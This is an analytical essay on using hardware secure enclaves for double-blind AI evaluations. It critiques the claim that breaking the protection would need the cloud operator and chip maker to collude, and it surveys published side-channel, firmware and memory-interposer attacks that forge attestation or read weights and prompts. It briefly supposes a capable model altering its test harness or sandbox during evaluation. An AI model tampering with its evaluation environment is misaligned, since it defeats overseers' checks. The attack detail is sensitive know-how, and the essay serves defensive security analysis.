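# Residual trust in confidential computing for AI evaluation: cloud operators, chip makers and the assumption that they do not collude

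## Keeping a model and a test secret from each other inside a secure enclave

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for protecting data while a processor works on it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit across a network, but a processor generally has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it from memory. Chip makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA now sell processors that encrypt part of the memory and isolate it from everything else on the machine, including the owner's software. This protected part, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, can hold one program or a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). A remote user can check what software the enclave loaded before sending it anything secret, through a procedure called attestation.

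Researchers have recently begun to use enclaves for testing AI models. A model's developer wants to keep its weights secret, because anyone with a copy of these learned numbers can run the model. The outside evaluator wants to keep the test prompts secret, because a model that has already seen them will do too well on the test. If both send their secrets into an enclave, the test can run there without either side seeing the other's. Google DeepMind and four partners have tried this method, called double-blind evaluation, on a Gemini model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

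With an enclave, the developer and the evaluator have much less need to trust each other. Instead they trust the chip maker, the cloud operator, and whoever signs and checks the enclave's software. Proponents defend this exchange by saying that the chip maker and the cloud operator would have to work together to break the protection. Whether that is true depends on the details of what an enclave does.

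### Why each side hides something

An evaluator usually sends prompts to a proprietary model over the internet through the developer's API, and the developer's servers receive them in plain text. If the developer logs the prompts, they may end up in a later training run, either deliberately or by oversight. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini pilot, cites two studies of leaked test data. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaked test data inflates scores, and that the inflation grows with the amount of leakage and the size of the model.

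Developers have mostly answered with promises, in the form of contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements under which they keep no record of the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that these have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may well be true, but an outsider can't check it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, find it unclear whether developers apply their zero-retention options to external evaluations, or whether anyone could verify it if they did. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark apparently didn't want to rely fully on such promises, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept the fully private set away from the API.

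Some test prompts are dangerous in themselves, such as those that probe a model's knowledge of cyberattacks. A developer who knows a test's method can also prepare for it without seeing any of the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel, speed and air pressure, and changed the car's behaviour accordingly. They add that an AI developer would not need such software, because developers usually know when a test is happening and control the system throughout.

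The evaluator could avoid all this by asking for the weights and running the model on its own computers, as evaluators already do with open-weight models, which anyone may download. But a proprietary model's weights are the developer's product. They cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and governments increasingly treat their theft as a matter of national security. Some evaluators get access to weights for high-stakes tests, but Trask and colleagues say these tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its employees. The researchers know of no outside evaluator who has been given a frontier model's weights unencrypted so that a benchmark could stay secret.

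Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe the information that the developer $M$ and the evaluator $E$ each want to keep from the other, $P_M$ and $P_E$, and the information each needs from the other, $R_M$ and $R_E$. If $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, which creates a privacy problem. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty either, the problem is mutual. "Information" here includes assurances as well as files and facts. The developer needs some assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed bounds and safeguarding whatever access it has. It has no real need to read the evaluator's prompts, but the obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation, which exposes them.

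Similarly, an evaluator running a benchmark needs the model's weights to produce answers but doesn't need to see them. Running an agreed computation where nobody can watch it would therefore satisfy both sides. But an evaluator who wants to study the model's internal activations needs some of what the developer is hiding, so the two have to negotiate over what the computation may reveal.

Bucknall and colleagues consider the option of giving both secrets to a neutral third party. The developer would have to give up some control, and somebody would have to make sure that the third party was trustworthy and unbiased. An enclave is, roughly, an attempt to use hardware as that third party.

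There is also a case against letting the evaluator keep secrets at all, because developers know their models best and can help. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but reply that an evaluator with deeper access could recover many of the benefits alone and would be more independent, though it would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew. The US government takes the demand for secrecy on both sides seriously enough to join research on it. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation will work with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the Gemini pilot, to research evaluations in which data, models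 or benchmarks have to stay confidential.

### Privacy and veracity

Enclaves address a problem that is older than AI evaluation and involves only one user, who rents a computer from a company they do not fully trust. Trask and colleagues name two risks. The company can look at all the data on its machines. It can also pretend to run the customer's program while running a different one, or the same one on different data, and send back false results. An enclave is meant to provide *privacy*, which means that the operator cannot read the data, and *veracity*, which means that the agreed program is the one that runs.

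An evaluation needs privacy to keep the prompts and the weights from leaking. It also needs veracity, because otherwise an operator could secretly test a better-behaved model in place of the real one, and keeping the prompts secret would not help.

The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, covers the same ground with three properties: data confidentiality, data integrity (nobody unauthorised can alter the data) and code integrity (nobody unauthorised can alter the program). Data confidentiality is privacy, and the two kinds of integrity make up veracity.

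The consortium's stated goal is that going through the platform's owner should not be an "economically or logically viable" attack, and it notes that nation states and some academic institutions may judge viability differently. "Cannot read" therefore means "cannot read at a reasonable cost". The consortium treats long, invasive physical attacks on the chip as out of scope, along with tampering with the processor at the factory or when it receives its keys, and switching the machine off. It counts cruder physical attacks, such as listening in on the wires between processor and memory, as in scope. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the vendors' own security targets exclude physical attacks as a whole. This disagreement matters when the cloud operator controls physical access to the machine.

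A user's protection also depends on how much of confidential computing they adopt, and adopting more of it is harder than renting a machine with the feature switched on. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) warns against treating confidential computing as a single control and ties its benefits to the level of integration, from the server up to the workload itself.

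### Attestation, step by step

A remote user can rely on an enclave only if they can tell it from an ordinary computer, and attestation lets them do so. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes the general scheme. The enclave produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party (here the developer or the evaluator) acts on the verdict. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and another party provides the reference values, which are the measurements the verifier should expect to see. One company can hold several of these roles.

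For an evaluation the procedure runs roughly as follows, in the version that Trask and colleagues describe.

1. During manufacture the chip maker burns secret numbers, different for every chip, into the processor. From these the processor derives a private signing key, which should never leave it, and a matching public key.
2. The chip maker publishes a certificate for that public key. Anyone who trusts the chip maker can now tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery. The chip's secrets and the certificates together are the root of trust.
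3. When an enclave starts, the processor generates a fresh memory-encryption key for it, separate from the signing key, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The hardware encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory, so an operator who copies the memory gets gibberish.
4. As the software loads, each layer measures the next before handing control to it. To measure is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short number that comes out differently if even one bit of the software changes. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel could go on to measure an application.
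5. The enclave generates a new key pair of its own and keeps the private half in protected memory.
6. The developer or the evaluator sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
7. The processor puts the measurements, the nonce and the enclave's new public key into a report, and signs it with a key that traces back to the root of trust.
8. The verifier follows the signature back to the chip maker's certificate, checks that the nonce is the one just sent, and compares every measurement with its reference value.
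9. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them. The evaluator makes its own check and sends the prompts in the same way.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a second protocol for testing models between parties who do not trust each other, carries out the last step using the enclave's key pair $(pk, sk)$. After checking the report, the developer computes $(k, c) \leftarrow \text{Encapsulate}(pk)$, where $k$ is an ordinary encryption key and $c$ is an encrypted copy of it that only the holder of $sk$ can open. The developer sends $c$ along with the weights, encrypted under $k$. Inside the enclave, $\text{Decapsulate}(sk, c)$ recovers $k$, which decrypts the weights. The evaluator does the same with its test code and dataset. The operator carries all these messages but cannot read them, provided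 that $sk$ exists only inside the enclave.

The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report made before somebody changed the software. The public key has to be inside the report because otherwise the operator could start a genuine enclave, forward its genuine report, and attach a key of its own. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong, and encrypt the weights with the operator's key. A measurement is useful only if the user has a reference value to compare it with, which the user can get either by rebuilding the software from its public source or by trusting somebody who has.

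The trusted computing base is everything that has to behave correctly for this to work. ANSSI divides it into the manufacturer's part, which is the processor, its memory encryption and the firmware that the chip maker signs, and the user's part, which is the software inside the enclave. In practice, cloud operators often supply some of that software too. For a virtual machine, Trask and colleagues list the firmware, kernel, startup system, container runtime and application, and note that a vulnerability in any one of them can in principle undo the protection. The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor, are closed source, so the user can rely only on the chip maker's assurances about them.

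### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement records what the enclave loaded. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that the values in the evidence may be much older than the signature on them, dating for example from when the machine booted. The nonce proves only that the processor signed the report recently, not that it measured the software recently.

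Trask and colleagues describe the signed hash as covering all the software running "at any given time", although by their own account of the mechanism, each layer is measured as it loads. This imprecision matters mainly because they later build on it. They speculate that if a highly capable model tried to alter its test harness or sandbox during an evaluation, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the instance would halt at once. Load-time measurement alone would not do this; it would require another component that keeps measuring the running software and can stop it.

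A correct hash also does not show that the software is safe. If an enclave runs a program that copies all incoming data to an outside address, the attestation will still show a genuine chip, a fresh nonce and a correct hash. Trask and colleagues give a subtler example, in which an enclave runs a remote-login server with its firewall off. The measurements match and the user sends the data, but an administrator then logs in and changes the code. They therefore want software that the user can inspect or otherwise has reason to trust, running on an operating system with keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login disabled. They also want the applications to have little or no ability to send messages out.

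Software written in good faith can still leak secrets. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example from elliptic curve cryptography, in which a program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number $n$. A common method goes through $n$ one binary digit at a time, doubling for a 0 and doubling then adding for a 1. The addition takes extra time and draws power differently, so somebody who measures the processor's power use closely enough can read the secret digit by digit without touching the encrypted memory. A programmer who anticipates this can prevent it by inserting a dummy addition for every 0, but the user cannot tell from a hash of the program whether the programmer did so.

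Veracity means that software with a known hash started on a genuine chip. A person has to read and test that software to establish whether it keeps secrets.

### From one user to two

The enclave described so far protects a customer from a cloud operator. A double-blind evaluation also needs to protect two customers of the same enclave from each other, and there is no special hardware for that. Trask and colleagues get from the first kind of protection to the second with the millionaires' problem, an old cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances.

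One of them starts an enclave containing a short open-source program that accepts one number from each of them, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the source code, request an attestation report and check that its hash matches the program they read. Then both send in their balances. Starting the enclave gives no advantage, because the hardware shuts out whoever launched it just as it shuts out the cloud operator. In the evaluation version, the only privilege of the party that launches the enclave is being able to switch it off.

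The program they agreed on is all that protects the two millionaires from each other. The hardware only ensures that they are communicating with that program. They still learn who is richer, and if one of them could run the program repeatedly with made-up balances, they could narrow down the other's true balance. An enclave protects the inputs of an agreed computation, but the parties must choose outputs that do not reveal those inputs. Schnabl and colleagues restrict their audit to a single aggregate result for a similar reason, and they concede that once ordinary users can send prompts to the model, extracting it through its answers "remains a residual gap".

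In a real evaluation, the code can be secret as well as the model and the test. A developer's inference code may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the test works. Each side must approve the program, but neither may be willing to show its part. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out portions of its code, as long as software in the enclave confirms that the hidden portions call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This is possible because even a secret program consists of small operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The scheme depends heavily on the list and on the program that enforces it.

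Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute took part in an early trial of joint approval in 2024. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the enclave produced certificates proving it had run only evaluation code that both sides had approved. Anthropic could see that code but not the dataset. From this trial and an earlier project with social media companies, Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. The trial is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, because its model was GPT-2 and its biology dataset was public. Neither side would have lost anything if the enclave had leaked, so the trial could show that the procedure worked but not that the enclave protected secrets.

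### The claim about collusion

Trask and colleagues say the enclave comes close to being a "trustless system", because "a compute provider and a hardware manufacturer" (the cloud operator and the chip maker) "would have to collude in order to compromise those guarantees". The guarantees are privacy and veracity, which they attribute to encryption at the hardware level. They later restate the claim in terms of motive, saying that a user who trusts that the two companies have "insufficient incentives to collude against them" can have very high confidence that nobody sees the data and that the right code is running.

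Relying on the cloud operator and the chip maker not to collude involves two claims. The first is that only the two companies acting together can break the enclave's protection. A single breach by either company alone, or by an outsider, would refute it. The second is that the two companies do not want to collude. This matters only if the first claim is true, because a company that can break the protection alone does not need the other's help.

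ANSSI independently states a slightly different version of the assumption. Its user need not trust the cloud operator, "assuming it does not collude with the Manufacturer", but already trusts the chip maker to meet the user's security requirements. The user therefore takes the chip maker's honesty and competence for granted, whereas Trask and colleagues seem to offer protection against either company as long as the other stays honest. ANSSI calls this a simplified view and says that real deployments are messier. Overall, it concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. If that is right, the claim about ability is false as stated.

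Assuming that the chip maker and the cloud operator do not collude rules out only one of the ways in which the protection might fail. Collusion is an agreement in which each company knowingly contributes something the other lacks. For example, the chip maker might certify a key that the operator keeps outside any chip. The operator could then run a sham enclave on an ordinary machine and use the key to sign whatever measurements the evaluator hopes to see.

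The assumption that the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude is meaningless when one company fills both roles. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a technology of Amazon's cloud division AWS, and they state that the parties have to trust the hardware vendor. In their case that vendor is AWS, which also runs the cloud. The cloud operator can also be the model owner. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model under test and the cloud, so the operator had a stake in the result.

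The protection can also fail through error, without any ill intent at the chip maker. Trask and colleagues concede that the root of trust is broken if a chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys with which it certifies chips. An operator who obtains a leaked key can use it without the chip maker's permission, and a rogue employee of the operator may be able to use it without the operator's. Flaws in the design of the processor or its firmware have the same effect. A mistake by one party therefore allows a single attacker to do what should have required two, whatever the incentives of the party that made the mistake.

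The incentive argument doesn't account for legal compulsion either. ANSSI puts attackers "with a very high power to coerce suppliers" in the same category as the manufacturer itself, and treats both as out of scope for confidential computing. A company under a court order or a secret government demand may comply even when it has strong commercial reasons to refuse. One order is enough if an attack needs only one company's help, and if it needs both the cloud operator and the chip maker, a government with authority over both can order each to help, even if neither wants to work with the other.

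## What the cloud operator can do without the chip maker's help

The cloud operator has a good deal of power over the chips it runs, so it is a natural place to start testing the claim that neither company can break an enclave alone. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The operator, which runs the chip, owns the motherboard and chooses its firmware. It also chooses the hypervisor, the program that starts virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, and employs the people who can open the case.

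Most research on how an operator could abuse this power concerns three technologies. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. According to Trask and colleagues, the Gemini pilot ran on TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode.

### What the operator keeps when nothing is broken

The operator can refuse to start an enclave and, like the party that launches it, can switch it off at any moment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists availability among the three properties that a trusted computer can offer, but attributes it to blockchains, which run on many machines at once. An enclave on one machine has no such backup. For an evaluation this is mostly a nuisance, because both sides will notice if the test stops halfway. An operator that also owned the model could end every evaluation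 it disliked, although it would have to guess from outside the enclave which ones those were.

Without the chip maker's help, a cloud operator can still learn something from network traffic. Everything that enters or leaves the enclave passes through the operator's network, and encryption hides a message's content but not its length or arrival time. An encrypted copy of a model's weights is about as long as the weights, so an operator who isn't the developer learns roughly how large the model is. If the prompts arrive one at a time, the delay before each answer gives some idea of how much the model wrote.

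A more serious problem is that the operator's software runs on the same processor as the enclave. The two share caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, and the operator's software can work out which parts of a cache the enclave has just touched. Researchers at UC San Diego, Google and the German security institute CISPA exploited this in an attack called TDXRay. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces and looks each one up. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the researchers followed these lookups through the cache and rebuilt users' prompts word for word from encrypted TDX machines, without breaking any cryptography. This would be a very serious failure for an evaluator, because the prompts are what it wants to hide, and the attestation report would still be genuine.

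Similar methods can expose the developer's secret. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. PowerHooK, a software attack on SEV-SNP, recovers parts of encryption keys from the processor's power readings. AMD replies that the researchers found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

Chip makers often leave it to programmers to defend against such side channels. A tokenizer that accessed the same memory whatever the prompt should defeat TDXRay, though it would run somewhat more slowly.

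### Inputs that nobody measured

A measurement covers only what the designers of the enclave's software decided to measure. The operator supplies everything else, including configuration files and the description of the hardware that the operating system reads when it starts. If one of these inputs affects what the software does, the operator can alter the software's behavior by changing that input, and the hash will still match.

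Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives several examples from a real product. Meta built the product, Private Processing, to offer AI summaries of WhatsApp messages that its own servers are not supposed to be able to read. It processes the messages inside SEV-SNP machines with confidential NVIDIA GPUs. This setup is close to a double-blind evaluation, with a model and somebody else's private text in an enclave on machines whose owner must not see the text. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of high severity.

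One flaw involved configuration files that the system loaded after taking its measurement. The files set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One such variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, makes a program load extra code first. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message to a secret server. The attestation check on users' phones would still have passed.

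Meta fixed this by restricting the variables in the files to letters, digits and a few symbols, and by checking for dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`. Trail of Bits draws the general rule that an enclave should either measure a piece of data or treat it as hostile. Treating data as hostile is the weaker option, because a list of dangerous variables covers only those that somebody thought of, but it lets an operator change harmless settings without changing the hash that every user expects.

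Trail of Bits also found that the measurement left out the ACPI tables, which the host gives each virtual machine to list the devices available to it. A malicious hypervisor could therefore have listed a fake device with access to any part of the protected memory, and the virtual machine would have granted that access as it started. Meta wrote a new bootloader that verifies the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

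The WhatsApp system also trusted the patch level that the firmware reported. An operator running old firmware with known vulnerabilities could have made it report a newer level. Meta now compares the reported level with the one in AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware cannot forge. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found that AMD's design itself allowed a cloud provider to mislead a third party into believing that a protected virtual machine was on a platform with secure, up-to-date firmware. The paper proposes small changes that would let outsiders detect a move to a vulnerable platform.

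Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, all minor, unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the issues as gaps in implementation, not flaws in the idea of an enclave, and cautiously endorses private AI in enclaves. I put more weight on its remark that other deployments are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

Before the fixes, an insider at Meta could have read the messages without AMD's help. Meta found this out because it paid for a thorough audit of a product with very many users. A one-off evaluation of one model on one set of prompts may well not get such an audit.

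### Attacks from the host's own software

Careful software inside the enclave does not help if the processor fails to keep the host out. In 2026 researchers published at least five attacks on SEV-SNP that work without physical access. They require only control of the host's software, which a cloud operator has by definition.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) exploits a flaw in AMD's Zen processors, from the first generation to the fifth. The attacker runs a thread on the same processor core as the enclave and shifts the enclave's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its working data and the addresses it should return to. This lets the attacker redirect the program. The researchers used the attack to recover an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature, get past two kinds of password check, and run their own code in the kernel of the protected machine (The Hacker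 News, 2026).

A team at ETH Zurich attacked SEV-SNP's start-up process. SEV-SNP depends on a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and a security processor on the chip has to set up this table at boot. In the attack, called Fabricked, malicious motherboard firmware causes the security processor's writes to be lost, so the table is never properly set up, but SEV-SNP still reports success. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeds every time. It lets the hypervisor read and write protected memory, switch an enclave into debug mode after it has passed attestation, and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats the motherboard firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, so this attack is one that SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent.

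AMD issued updates, but variants followed. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes Staleus, in which the security processor and the ordinary cores have different versions of the same memory, and the hypervisor can again read and write inside a fully attested machine. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, with much the same results as Fabricked. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that Mior became public in November 2026 together with Skyfall, which lets a malicious hypervisor read an enclave's data but not change it.

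An evaluator can defend itself against a published attack of this kind by requiring patched firmware. Trask and colleagues note that AMD and Intel bind the firmware's security version into the key that signs the report. A verifier can therefore reject reports from firmware older than a chosen version, but it has to know which version contains the fix. AMD published its notice about StackWarp, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026), on 15 January and did not add a table of the relevant version values until 27 February.

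Patches also take time to reach the machines. The Hacker News reports that AMD's SEV firmware fix for Mior was dated 12 August, but that AMD didn't plan to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware until December, a month after the attack became public. Patches also can't protect customers before anyone reports the flaw. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and an operator who had found it earlier could have used it against customers even if all their checks passed.

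These five attacks all concern AMD, so they do not apply to the Gemini pilot, which used Intel's TDX. But Unmitigated Risk lists two software attacks on TDX from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler, in addition to TDXRay. The AMD attacks do disprove the general claim that an operator needs the chip maker's cooperation. The operator can instead exploit a flaw that the chip maker has not yet fixed and may not know about.

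### Attacks on the memory

An operator can also open the machine. Its memory is encrypted and the keys stay in the processor, but several teams have shown that an attacker does not need the keys.

This is possible because of two features of the encryption. First, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains, it is deterministic, so the same data under the same key always gives the same encrypted text. Anyone who records the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values and compile what Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls a "ciphertext-to-plain-text dictionary". Second, the processor cannot check whether encrypted data is current. If an attacker replaces the data with an older encrypted copy from the same place in memory, the copy decrypts without any error.

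Intel and AMD accepted these weaknesses to protect more memory. The first version of SGX did check that data was current, but it covered only 128 megabytes, far too little for the weights of a modern language model. The researchers behind one of the attacks think a real defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

The table compares the five main attacks. All but BadRAM use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

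| Attack | Hardware tested | Access needed | Cost | What the researchers obtained | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to a memory module | About $10 | False attestation | No attack shown |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Interposer | Under $50 | SGX memory in plain text, an SGX key used for attestation, false SEV-SNP attestation | No attack shown |
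| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Interposer | About $1,000 | SGX attestation key | No attack shown |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Interposer | About $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines, other secret keys from AMD machines | Defeated with the Intel keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit to fit an interposer, then software | $159 in parts | TDX memory in plain text, false TDX attestation | No attack shown |

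BadRAM exploits a chip that has been on memory modules since the late 1990s and holds what heise online's *BadRAM* calls "a kind of digital data sheet". If this chip gives a false size for the module, two addresses can lead to the same memory, and the operator can access protected data through the second one. Intel and AMD responded with a check at start-up. Battering RAM evades that check by creating the double addresses after the machine has started.

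WireTap was published within days of Battering RAM. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, the two teams, one American and one European, arrived at similar methods independently. WireTap only observes memory traffic. According to Keysight (2025), an attacker can use the key it extracts to produce reports that look the same as those of a genuine enclave.

Both of these attacks worked on an older generation of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail, published a few weeks later by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, works on newer machines. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines whose attestation status was fully up to date, so requiring the latest patches would not have protected an evaluator from this attack.

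TEE.fail is also the attack that matters most for AI, because it affects GPUs. SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security* reports that the extracted keys can compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing as well. The researchers ran GPU work outside any enclave while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. A confidential GPU depends on the processor enclave that sends it data, so a genuine GPU report gives little assurance once an attacker can forge the processor's report. The Gemini pilot relied on the same combination of TDX and an NVIDIA GPU. In an evaluation attacked this way, the operator could read both the developer's weights and the evaluator's prompts from memory.

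*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs even less equipment. An interposer makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first such attack on DDR5 to change memory contents, whereas TEE.fail only read them. One of the DDRop researchers works at Google, a large cloud operator.

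Against TDX, the team switched another customer's enclave into debug mode, copied its memory in plain text and then restored its settings, so that the customer saw no sign of tampering. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working. They also started their own enclave, running any software they liked, and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted program. An operator could use this method to pass off its own program as the software that a developer and an evaluator had agreed on. Both would check the attestation report, find the expected measurement with a valid signature from a genuine Intel chip, and send their secrets to a program that copied them.

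TDX has an optional mode that adds a cryptographic check to the memory. This mode stops the attack on another customer's enclave but not the forged measurement, because the operator launches the false enclave itself and crosses no boundary between customers. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effects on AMD's SEV-SNP are more limited. A simple software patch will not fix Intel's or AMD's chips.

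### How far one stolen key reaches

An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can run a sham enclave on any computer, just as they could if a corrupt chip maker certified an extra key for them. The nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker receives it and can sign it with the extracted key.

The stolen key need not come from the operator's own machines. If a verifier accepts any genuine chip of a certain type, a key from a second-hand server will do. Suppose that the verifier accepts $N$ chips and that each key has leaked with an independent probability $p$. The chance that at least one usable key is in the wrong hands is

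$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With 100,000 chips and a probability of one in 100,000 for each, this comes to about 63 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a system that accepts every genuine chip is only as secure as the worst-guarded one.

Trail of Bits found a milder version of the problem in the WhatsApp system, whose attestation reports at first contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and connection keys and presented them from any server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a single connection. This prevents the reuse of a stolen report, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can still sign a new report for every connection.

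If a key is stolen, the chip maker can add its certificate to a published list of revoked certificates, and verifiers will reject any report signed with that key. This works well once somebody knows which key has leaked. Academic researchers publish their results, but an operator that had extracted a key for its own use would keep it secret, and an interposer that only reads data leaves no trace in the attestation. The chip maker could instead revoke every chip of a vulnerable type, but this would also shut out all the honest customers, and it may not happen quickly. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 vulnerable SGX platforms still had a trusted status months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

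DDRop, by contrast, forges a report without extracting any key. It makes the chip sign a false measurement with its own key. This confines the damage to machines that the attacker has physically reached, but it also leaves no leaked key for the chip maker to find and revoke.

### The replies from the chip makers

AMD and Intel do not dispute these results. AMD's response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop. AMD had set out this position in its technical paper on SEV-SNP before these attacks appeared. Both companies promise less protection than the Confidential Computing Consortium expects of the technology.

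The guards, locks and cameras at a cloud operator's data centres are a good defence against outsiders who might walk in with a circuit board, but not against the operator, because the guards work for it. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". They also list others who could gain access without the company's approval, including rogue technicians and contractors, someone who tampers with the memory modules during delivery, and a government that compels access.

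The chip makers' defence contradicts the claim about collusion. If physical attacks are out of scope, the chip maker does not promise that the enclave will withstand a cloud operator with physical access to the machine. An evaluator who relies on the enclave is then trusting the operator not to open the server's case, or at least to stop its employees from doing so.

An enclave makes an attack by the operator harder to carry out and harder to pass off as an accident, but the operator can still do it without the chip maker's help. Without an enclave, any administrator could read the prompts from memory in an afternoon, whereas with one, somebody has to fit a device or install malicious firmware, and risk being caught. All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and several took specialists a long time to develop. But a cloud company could easily afford the equipment, which has a published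 price of $159 for DDRop, and DDRop's designs and code are public.

### Proving where the machine stands

A verifier can guard against stolen keys by requiring proof that the enclave is running in a known data centre. It can check the key against a register of the chips installed there and reject a key from any other chip. The cloud operator can also sign a statement that the enclave is on one of its machines. Another method is to time the machine's response. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that answers within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres.

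The WhatsApp system has something like the register. Trail of Bits reports that Meta added controls over which processors the system could trust, and that it publishes the identities of authorised machines in external logs. This reduces $N$ in the formula above from every chip of the right type to those on the list, so a thief who extracts a key from a second-hand server can no longer use it to impersonate WhatsApp.

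All three methods assume that the data centre is safe, but if the operator is the suspect, it is the least safe place for the machine. The operator's own signature adds nothing in that case. A register compiled by the operator is little better, and even an accurate one lists chips that the operator's staff can reach with an interposer. The timing test shows that the key is nearby, but it could be on an ordinary server in the next rack.

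A proof of location could constrain the operator only if someone else controlled access to the machine or inspected it often enough to find an interposer. In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google, and even a perfect proof of location would only have assured them that the prompts were in a building run by Google.

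## What the chip maker must be trusted for

Even an evaluator who fully trusts the cloud operator depends on the chip maker for almost everything it learns from attestation. The chip maker creates or certifies the key that signs each attestation report. It also signs the processor's microcode (small programs that carry out individual instructions) and the firmware of the separate security processor that manages enclaves. A chip should refuse to load either without that signature. The chip maker also publishes the lists that verifiers use to check which firmware versions are up to date and which certificates it has withdrawn.

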